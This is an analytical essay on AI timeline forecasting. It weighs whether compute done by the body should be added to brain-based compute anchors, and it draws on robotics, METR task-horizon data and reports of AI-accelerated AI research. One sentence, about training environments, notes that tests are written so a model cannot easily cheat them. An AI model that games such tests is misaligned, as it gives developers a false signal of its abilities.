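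Georg Ostrovski and colleagues built a machine version in 2021. One program learned Atari games by playing them, while a second with the same design learned only from the first one's play. The second did far worse on most games, despite having the same data. It could misestimate a move's value and never try the move, so nothing corrected the error. Letting it learn from a modest amount of its own play closed much of the gap.

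A program can also choose among recordings. Talfan Evans and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a model on pictures with captions. The model selected batches on which its own error was still high but a reference model's error was low. It matched earlier systems with as little as a tenth of the computation. The method needed a small, carefully chosen collection to train the reference model, so people had done some of the selecting.

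A factor of ten matters, but simply multiplying the lifetime anchor by it could count some of the same effect twice. Cotra's thousandfold increase already allows for AI systems learning slowly, and passive data may be one reason they do.

### Learning from a child's head camera

Recordings from a camera on a child's head come closer to testing how useful the child's experience is for training. They reflect the child's choices about where to look, although a model trained on them can't choose for itself. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video recorded by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. They trained a network to match video frames with the words people were saying at the time.

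They then gave the network a word and four pictures. It chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, scored 66.7% on the same test. The result shows that a small amount of ordinary experience can teach a simple network to connect some words with things. The test covered only 22 words, most of them for common objects, so it doesn't show that the network learned language as the child did.

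Estimates of how much video a machine would need to match human vision have varied by orders of magnitude. In 2021 Emin Orhan estimated that existing methods would need a million years or more of humanlike experience to recognise ImageNet photographs as well as people do. In 2023 he estimated that 20,000 hours, about what a child sees by the age of five, would be enough if model size and image resolution increased along with the amount of video. Both figures are extrapolations from much smaller experiments. The difference between them is a reason not to treat the data needs of one kind of model as a requirement of vision in general.

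### What training environments cost now

AI laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning in environments such as imitation websites, office software and programming projects with automatic tests. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

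The comparison is between different companies in different years, and most of the $1 billion pays people to invent tasks, build the software and write tests that a model can't easily cheat, rather than paying for computation. Running the finished software takes little computation compared with running the model. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second. At 2 FLOP per parameter, it performs 1e13 FLOP/s. A desktop processor running a program the model has written performs about 4e10 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of that. Slow tests can still waste money by leaving expensive chips idle until the results arrive.

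Training robots is more demanding because the simulation has to model contact, friction and soft materials accurately. Simulating a body in one-millimetre cubes, at 7e14 FLOP/s, would raise training compute by 7% under the formula that includes *E*. A developer could avoid most of this increase by using coarser cubes or by letting the robot practise on real objects.

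## Checking the estimates against AI systems with and without bodies

The estimates so far come from counting cells, synapses and arithmetic operations. Existing AI systems let us check them without relying on those counts. If eyes, nerves and limbs did a large share of the computation behind abstract thought, a system without them should do badly at abstract tasks even with plenty of compute.

If a system without a body succeeds at a task, its compute was enough to replace whatever the body contributes to that task. Failure is less informative, because the system may need a body but may just as well need more data or better training.

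### Abstract work without a body

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed his own checks.

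Claude can take in pictures, but it has no movable eyes, spinal cord or hands. Alpöge has all of these, and he guided the work for months, so perhaps he supplied what Claude lacked. Torres (2026) notes in a news digest, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, that OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. It is harder to argue that a person supplied what the AI lacked in those cases, because a single prompt leaves little room to contribute.

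Software work gives a broader measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of those tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

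The exact horizon is less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people take very different amounts of time on the same task, and an error as large as that spread would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at one 40-hour work week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

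Models do much worse at ordinary office work than these figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One projection for September 2026 had models completing 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's own central estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

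The pattern of AI failures points to a cause other than the lack of a body. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes no more eyesight or balance than writing a program does. The difference is that a computer can check a program automatically, so developers can reward a model many thousands of times for getting it right. Nobody can easily do that for a philosophical argument. The newest models still have no bodies, yet their evaluation designs improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

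### How the compute compares with a human lifetime

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 1e26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many models used considerably less.

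"Most" allows for exceptions, so the limit may not apply to the model that worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it, and he considers 3e26 FLOP for one version of Fable. Training compute also excludes whatever compute Claude used during the months of work on the proof.

A model trained with 1e26 FLOP has used 100 times the compute in Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor (1e24), but only a hundredth of her final median (1e28). However, she stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a like-for-like comparison would count the 2026 models' training compute as much more than 1e26 FLOP.

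The comparison can't measure how much computation a body does. Suppose the rest of the body did nine times as much as the brain, so that a human lifetime took 1e25 FLOP. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP would still have used ten times as much, and its success would look the same. The comparison does put an upper limit on the extra computation a model needs because it lacks a body. For the tasks these models can already do, that extra computation is no more than the total used to train them, which companies can already afford.

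### What models may inherit from people

A defender of embodied cognition can reasonably reply that Claude learned from text written by people with eyes and hands, some of whom worked out geometry by drawing it and mechanics by dropping things. A model may learn their results from the text without doing the physical work itself.

Matej Hoffmann and Shubhan Parag Patni, roboticists at the Czech Technical University in Prague, write in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) that what a model extracts from texts, images and videos is largely disembodied. It is at most "indirectly" embodied, because people made the material from a human point of view. In their example, a language model can discuss riding a bicycle without having what a robot would need to ride one.

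The Riemann proof relied on earlier work. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

A rough sum indicates how large this inheritance is. A model trained on ten trillion tokens reads about 7.5 trillion words. If people had typed them all at 120 words a minute, or two a second, their brains would have performed:

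**7.5e12 words ÷ 2 words per second × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 4e27 FLOP**

That is about 40 times a training run of 1e26. Counting the thinking writers do before they type would raise the figure, and excluding copied text, which is much of the text on the internet, would lower it.

But nearly all of that computation took place in brains. By the earlier estimates, two retinas add about 0.2% to the brain's computation, and the spinal cord and gut add about 0.4%. Together they would account for around 2e25 of the 4e27 FLOP, which is less than the training run. So the inheritance argument is a better reason to distrust the whole lifetime anchor than to raise it to account for the body. People inherit knowledge too. Alpöge didn't rediscover number theory, and a child raised without language or teachers would never come close to doing so.

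The defender can answer that operations are the wrong thing to count. By trying things with their bodies, people discovered facts, such as that a full cup spills when it tips or that a certain knot slips. A sentence can record such a fact in a few bytes, but an AI without that sentence would have to act in the world, or in a good simulation, to discover it.

This matters for replacement cost, which allows the AI to use the most efficient substitute available. In the early 1600s Henry Briggs spent years calculating tables of logarithms. Afterwards, anyone with the book could look one up in seconds, so replacing his work took only a copy of the book. Similarly, if people have already written down what they learned through their bodies, an AI can replace that experience just by reading about it, and later developers can reuse the text.

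Lacking a body is a greater disadvantage for an AI system when people have written little about the task. Few people, for example, have described exactly how hard to grip a wet glass. A forecaster who thinks models mostly inherit such knowledge from human writing should therefore expect them to struggle with unfamiliar materials, new machines and skills that people find hard to put into words. A forecaster who thinks models can work such things out for themselves should expect only a modest loss in performance.

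Some evidence already counts against inheritance as a full explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The higher-scoring models, which have no bodies, evidently gained something from reinforcement learning that didn't show up as better prediction of human writing.

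AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, had no human games to copy. It started with the rules, learned entirely by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A sceptic can say that practice only brings out abilities that text has already supplied, but that is harder to say of AlphaGo Zero. Go is a small domain with exact rules, though, so the program learned only one abstract skill.

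### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Tests of spatial reasoning would help if they used problems nobody has written about. For example, a program could join cubes at random, describe the shape, and ask which of four drawings shows it from behind. It could generate millions of such questions with their answers. Researchers could then compare models' scores on these shapes with their scores on equally complicated familiar objects. If the models mainly inherit their spatial reasoning from human writing, their scores should fall much more than people's do when the shapes are unfamiliar.

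The test needs two versions, one with pictures and one with the cubes' coordinates in text, because a model might reason well but misread a drawing. It also matters whether the model can write code, because a short program can use the coordinates to rotate the shape in a few operations per cube, much as the button in Tetris rotates a piece. A model that fails on its own but succeeds with a program lacks spatial imagination, which the program replaces with very little computation.

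Tests of physical reasoning need a different design, because descriptions of familiar physics are common on the internet. Researchers could describe a simulated world where, for example, friction increases with speed in an unusual way, and give people and models the same number of trials before they predict what a sliding block will do. The trials would show whether a model can discover something new for itself and how much compute it uses to do so.

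A more direct experiment would remove part of the inheritance. Researchers could train two models with the same compute, but filter descriptions of movement, touch and space out of one model's data, then test both on mathematics and code. If the model with filtered data did worse, they could increase its training compute until it caught up. The increase would measure, in FLOP, how much compute it takes to replace what was removed, which can't be learned by counting neurons. The filtering would be difficult, though, because bodily language is everywhere, even in phrases like "grasp an idea" and "follow an argument."

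The opposite experiment adds bodily experience. Hoffmann and Patni describe Gato, a 2022 model that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack coloured blocks with a robot arm. To learn whether training on robot data improved its chat, researchers would need to compare Gato with an otherwise identical model trained without that data. If touch and movement provide something that text lacks, the model trained with robot data should need less training to reach the same score on reasoning tests.

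### What current robots do with their bodies

Robots provide the other half of the check, since people plainly use their bodies for physical work.

Hoffmann and Patni trace how researchers brought large models into robotics between 2022 and 2024. At first, the researchers had a language model plan the steps of a task. Then they used models trained on images and text to describe the scene, and other models to write the code that moved the robot. Finally, systems such as RT-2 combined these jobs in one network that turns a camera image and an instruction directly into an action.

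Hoffmann and Patni call the result "weakly embodied". RT-X, a successor to RT-2, outputs seven numbers that set the position, angle and opening of the gripper. Its output doesn't include the joints of the arm or the forces between the gripper and the object. Each number has 256 possible levels, so each action carries 7 × log₂(256) = 56 bits. Hoffmann and Patni say such models produce 3 to 10 actions a second, which makes 170 to 560 bits a second. This is well below the 1,490 bits a second that Haeufle and colleagues' simulated walker needed for its muscle commands.

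The models make just as little use of the shape of the sensors. In a housefly's eye, the facets are packed more tightly towards the front. As the fly moves forward, objects at the side sweep past faster than those ahead, and the uneven spacing compensates, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit works across the whole eye. An engineer can build a camera with similarly uneven spacing, but a network trained on ordinary photographs is fitted to evenly spaced pixels.

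A weakly embodied robot also learns passively. Usually a person steers it by remote control, and the model learns from the recording. Hoffmann and Patni compare this to the kitten that rode in the basket in Held and Hein's carousel. Unlike the kitten, the robot can learn from recorded motor commands, but it still can't try something else and see what happens.

Many researchers who build these systems disagree about what follows from this. Hoffmann and Patni themselves say that a large part of the field thinks enough data will "solve robotics". Some evidence supports this view. The Open X-Embodiment project pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, and a model trained on several robots did better at its tasks than one trained on a single robot. Another group found that data from robots moving around made a robot arm better at handling objects. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported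 that it had recorded 270,000 hours of objects being handled, about 17 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. It found that its larger models kept improving with more data after its smallest ones had stalled.

Hoffmann and Patni reply that sharing works because the models ignore the differences between bodies and treat every robot as a gripper with a position. They think that the more a model represents of each robot's own joints and sensors, the less the robots can learn from one another. Hoffmann, writing alone, prefers reinforcement learning for a particular body, partly in simulation, so that the robot can learn to exploit its own mechanics. The results from pooled data don't refute this, because most involve picking things up and putting them down. Threading a needle or catching a falling plate would be a better test of whether a gripper's position is enough.

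### What limits robots

If computation were the main thing robots lacked, more of it should make them dexterous. The available figures suggest otherwise.

In February 2025 the American robot maker Figure described Helix, a system that let two humanoid robots put away groceries they had never seen before. It has a 7-billion-parameter network that interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and an 80-million-parameter network that adjusts the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second. Figure didn't need a data centre to run them, because both networks fit on the robot's own processors. Suppose each network takes in the equivalent of 500 tokens per update, at 2 FLOP per parameter:

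**Slow network: 2 × 7e9 × 500 × 9 ≈ 6e13 FLOP/s**

**Fast network: 2 × 8e7 × 500 × 200 ≈ 1.6e13 FLOP/s**

The total is about 8% of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The figure of 500 tokens is a guess, but even with ten times as many, the robot's total would still be below that estimate.

Dividing the work between the two networks saves a lot of compute, since running the large network 200 times a second would take 1.4e15 FLOP/s, more than the brain estimate. Similarly, in animals the brain sends the spinal cord simple commands, such as a speed and a direction, and local circuits work out the details. Hoffmann and Patni suggest that large robot models could do the same. The fast network's 1.6e13 FLOP/s is a generous estimate of the compute those details need, because the network also does work that the brain's own motor areas do in people. It is 1.6% of the brain estimate and would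 raise training compute in Cotra's formula by about 3%.

Robot walking has developed differently. Hoffmann and Patni attribute the agility of Boston Dynamics' Atlas to careful engineering and to model predictive control, which constantly replans the robot's movements. The earlier estimate put this replanning at 1e11 FLOP/s, far less than Helix uses to handle groceries.

Data is a more serious limit, especially for touch. Hoffmann and Patni write that there is "no touch on the Internet". Different cameras record much the same image of a scene, but a recording from a robot's fingertips depends on the hand, the sensor and how the hand was moving. People learn what an object feels like by squeezing it and running their fingers over it, so a passive recording leaves out the most useful part. This is the inheritance argument in reverse, since robots struggle most where people have left the least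 data for a model to learn from.

Speed and hardware also matter. Hoffmann and Patni consider 3 to 10 actions a second too slow for real tasks. More compute could make a robot act faster, but the robot has to carry the processor and battery, and a faster program still can't detect that a glass is slipping if the gripper has no sensors.

### Text, pictures and physical work

Forecasters have little reason to add the body's computation to their estimates for text and code. Models already produce both with known amounts of training computation, and the human writing that may have reduced the computation they needed will remain available.

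Pictures and video are less clear, because the photographer has already decided where to point the camera, when to press the button and what to put in the middle. A model trained on photographs benefits from the photographer's eye movements without having to search the scene itself. A camera on a robot or a street corner has no photographer, so the system has to do the searching. AdaptiveNN's results suggest that searching takes less computation than processing everything in full detail, but a model that scores well on photographs may do worse on what such a camera records.

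For physical work, adding a few percent to the brain estimate is reasonable, but the main problem is that robots have poor touch sensing in their fingers and too little training. Both could remain even if the compute estimate were doubled. It makes more sense to forecast physical work separately, with an allowance for collecting data and building better hands.

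## Converting an adjustment into years

Adding a few percent to the compute an AI needs delays the forecast date by only days or weeks, because the compute available to developers grows severalfold each year.

### The conversion rule

Suppose a developer can afford an amount *C* of effective compute today, and that this amount grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the developer can afford *C* × *g*^*t*. If training takes an amount *R*, the developer can pay for it when the two are equal:

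**t = ln(R / C) ÷ ln(g)**

Now suppose a correction multiplies the requirement by *k*. The logarithm of *k* × *R* is ln(k) + ln(R), so the date moves by:

**delay = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)**

The formula no longer contains *R* or *C*, so a forecaster can calculate the delay without knowing how much compute a transformative model takes or when somebody will train one.

| Increase in the requirement (*k*) | *g* = 3.6 | *g* = 10.7 | *g* = 30 |
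|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1.01) | 2.8 days | 1.5 days | 1.1 days |
| 2 times | 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 1,000 times | 5.4 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected growth of 3.6 times a year. The middle column multiplies Epoch AI's later figures for yearly growth in physical compute (3.6 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times). The last column uses newer, less certain estimates.

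These delays apply to increases in training compute. With Cotra's data exponent of 0.8, multiplying run-time compute by *r* multiplies training compute in her neural network anchors by *r*^1.8:

**delay = 1.8 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g)**

If required training compute scales as run-time compute to the power 1.8, a tenfold increase in run-time compute delays the forecast date by 1.7 years when available training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or by 3.2 years when it grows 3.6-fold. Applying this exponent to Cotra's whole forecast overstates the delay, since her other anchors rise by less.

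### How fast effective compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. This fits its other figures, because spending on training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates from different sources, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central figure of 6. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the algorithms and data were the same, so differences in ability showed how much extra compute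 helps by itself. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. The best models were also improving by 0.297 points a year for which compute couldn't account:

**exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute needed each year**

Multiplying 5 by 6 gives the 30 in the table. But the 6 depends heavily on the Llama family, and Ho and colleagues report a full range of 1 to 50. Combined with Epoch AI's 5, that range means a tenfold increase in training compute would correspond to anything from 5 months to 1.4 years.

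A single growth rate may be too simple. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that saves a tenth of the compute in small training runs and three quarters in runs 100,000 times larger. If many algorithms behave this way, a correction that requires a larger training run also makes better algorithms more valuable, which shortens the delay a little.

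Growth could also slow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that spending on compute also pays for the experiments that improve algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. In their model, the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth in compute. If a slowdown halved ln(*g*), every delay in the table would double.

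Cotra's long-run assumptions about budgets, chip prices and algorithms imply slower growth, about 2.5 times a year instead of 3.6. At that rate, the delays are about 40% longer than in the first column.

### Adding up the parts of the body

This calculation combines the earlier estimates of the compute needed to replace each part. Each part has a main estimate and a much higher one that rests on harsh or doubtful assumptions, such as replacing the retina with compute-intensive neural networks. The two jobs are remote desk work, such as programming and writing reports, and physical work, such as cleaning a kitchen.

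For physical work, suppose the AI needs the extra computation given by the main estimate for each part, unless the highest estimate is right. For desk work, suppose it needs no extra computation unless the highest estimate is right, since it can receive text directly and has no legs to control. The probabilities are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| Part | Main estimate, % of brain | Highest estimate, % of brain | Chance of highest, desk work | Average added, desk work | Chance of highest, physical work | Average added, physical work |
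|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both retinas | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | 0.20% | 5% | 1.19% |
| Eye movements | 0.07 | 27 | 2% | 0.54% | 10% | 2.76% |
| Other nerve tissue | 0.4 | 40 | 1% | 0.40% | 5% | 2.38% |
| Mechanics | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.81% |
| Total | 0.68 | 88.6 | | 1.14% | | 7.14% |

For example, other nerve tissue adds 0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.38% to physical work. The highest figure for mechanics is the compute used by the fast network that moves Figure's robots. It gets a probability of one half because a working robot uses that much.

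With a growth rate of 10.7, the delay for desk work is:

**1.8 × ln(1.0114) ÷ ln(10.7) ≈ 0.0086 years, or 3 days**

The same calculation for physical work gives 19 days. With Cotra and Davidson's growth rate of 3.6, the first delay rises to 6 days and the delay for physical work rises to 35 days. If all four of the highest estimates were right, run-time compute would rise by 89% and the delay would be about six months at a growth rate of 10.7, or eleven months at 3.6.

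Even these figures are biased upward, because they include every addition as part of the trained model and add the retina to eye movements, and the nerves to mechanics, without subtracting any overlap.

The brain estimate matters far more. Moving from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, which spans four orders of magnitude, delays the date by seven years at a growth rate of 10.7 and by thirteen years at 3.6. The seven-year delay is over a hundred times the delay for physical work. To delay the forecast by even one year at 10.7, the rest of the body would have to do about 2.7 times as much computation as the brain.

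A correction in the other direction could easily be larger than the one for the body. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) guesses that leaving out the brain's work on things an AI doesn't need, such as smell, would cut the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of about two. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) Halving the estimate would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

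### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Cotra's forecast was off by many years, mainly because of the growth rate it assumed. In 2025 John Crox reviewed Davidson's version of the model using Epoch AI's data, and Astral Codex Ten applies most of his criticisms to Cotra's version too. Both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices, though they didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was 200%.

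Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the classifier that had started the boom in neural networks. By 2019 the best design needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

She then assumed slower progress than that. Many researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test like image classification, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Training one might also depend on separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but she should have adjusted in the other direction. AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019, and later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where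 researchers have already found most of the savings.

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

An error in the growth rate does more damage than an error in the requirement, because it changes the whole wait:

**new wait = old wait × ln(old g) ÷ ln(new g)**

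Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away. Replacing her growth rate of 3.6 with 10.7 multiplies that by 0.54, which gives 17 years and a date of 2037. Replacing her slower long-run rate of 2.5 instead gives about 2032. These figures are rough because her growth rates changed over time, but the correction moves the date 15 to 20 years earlier, whereas accounting for the body moved it by 19 days.

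The two errors can also be compared as amounts of compute. The correction for physical work raises the training requirement by 13%. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6, so the growth error passed 13% in about six weeks and reached a factor of 230 after five years.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from the early 2040s to 2030. Faster growth explains only about half of this change. The rest comes from a lower estimate of the effective compute needed, based on how much AI research AI systems could already do.

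Some readers noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two inputs, and gave the algorithm forecast as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had forecast. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values, not ranges, for algorithmic progress and chip prices. If Cotra had given growth the same wide range as the brain estimate, she would probably have assigned more than 10% probability to the early dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

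### Should brain anchors set dates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of danger from advanced AI, thought the method was wrong from the start. He argued that evolution and engineers search for designs differently, so the compute one used is weak evidence about how much the other will need. He also expected new ideas that wouldn't fit into a smooth rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares this to flight, since nobody in 1900 could build an aeroplane with any amount of money, but many people could by 1920.

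*Thoughts on hardware* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. So he thinks the requirement could fall far below the brain's computation. If he is right, the brain estimate is a poor guide to the requirement, and adding a retina makes that estimate only slightly larger.

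Holden Karnofsky accepts many of the criticisms but still finds the method useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess. Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, and it assumes that developers will train one huge model by trial and error, which Karnofsky considers unlikely.

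He uses it to judge which probabilities are reasonable. On Cotra's assumptions, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to try even once. They would also have had forty years to solve other problems. It would be mildly surprising if nobody had built transformative AI by then.

| Date | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
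|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The anchors support Karnofsky's lower limits better than his upper ones. If a certain amount of compute is enough, transformative AI should arrive soon after people can afford that amount and have solved the other problems. But somebody may find a way to do it with less, so an early date is still possible. Karnofsky's ceiling of 50% for 2036 rested partly on his view that there was no particular reason to expect a new approach within 15 years. Today many forecasters would give a higher probability without assuming a new approach.

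Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that AI would arrive sooner, either because existing methods paid off quickly or because somebody found better ones. He emphasised better methods, but so far existing ones have paid off. Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had bet, and that correcting her growth figures would have produced a remarkably good forecast.

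Karnofsky's use of the anchors is more defensible on this evidence, provided that they limit only how late a forecast can reasonably be. Computation in the rest of the body could make that limit too early, because an estimate that omits it may be too low. But allowing for all four of the highest estimates in the table would move the limit by less than a year.

### What current forecasts use instead

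Older brain-based forecasts still have a respectable record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Moravec was less consistent. In 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040.

The newer model keeps effective compute but no longer gets the requirement from the brain. Its makers think that existing AI systems now provide better evidence. They take METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and guess how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Then they adjust the trend for three things:

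- Compute, money and the supply of researchers may grow more slowly.
- AI may speed up AI research.
- Each doubling of task length may become easier than the last.

The guess about task length replaces the guess about the brain, but it has its own problems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, says she predicted in January that the best model would reach a task length of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite the wide interval, she decided that her forecast had been much too cautious.

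Forecasters are also paying more attention to AI's effect on AI research. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, crossing that gap would take seven years. In his simulation it typically took three, because AI helped speed up the later stages.

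There is now some direct evidence of this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

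METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If AI quadrupled research labour and nothing else changed, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling compute as well would make it four times as fast. The difference matters for a forecast because companies can't keep multiplying their compute as easily as they can run more copies of a model they already have.

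Cotra's forecasts now rest on this kind of evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extending the trend implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's study. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical.

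If progress is twice as fast, ln(*g*) doubles, so every delay halves. The correction for physical work falls from 19 days to about 10.

### When a correction for the body still matters

Adding a correction for the body to a forecast based on METR's trend would count the same compute twice, because the models' results already reflect whatever extra compute they needed.

The trend doesn't cover physical work, however, and the conversion rule doesn't apply to delays from collecting touch data or building better robot hands. More training compute doesn't by itself improve a hand. If suitable hands took two years longer to develop than the software, that delay would be about forty times as long as the 19-day correction for compute.

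Run-time compute can also matter more for a robot than it does for training. Suppose a robot has to carry its own processor, its maker can't spend more on it, and the software isn't getting more efficient. If its processor improves at the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips, by 49% a year per dollar, the delay from needing 7.14% more compute is:

**ln(1.0714) ÷ ln(1.49) ≈ 0.17 years, or two months**

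Using the highest estimates for all four parts, the robot would be delayed by about 19 months. The delay would be shorter if its maker could improve the software or run part of it on a distant computer.

Evidence from the body could change a forecast most by changing estimates of the brain's computation. Carlsmith got a range of 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s by scaling up the compute-intensive retina networks. At a growth rate of 10.7, using that range instead of his central estimate would delay a brain-based forecast by 1.7 to 8.7 years.
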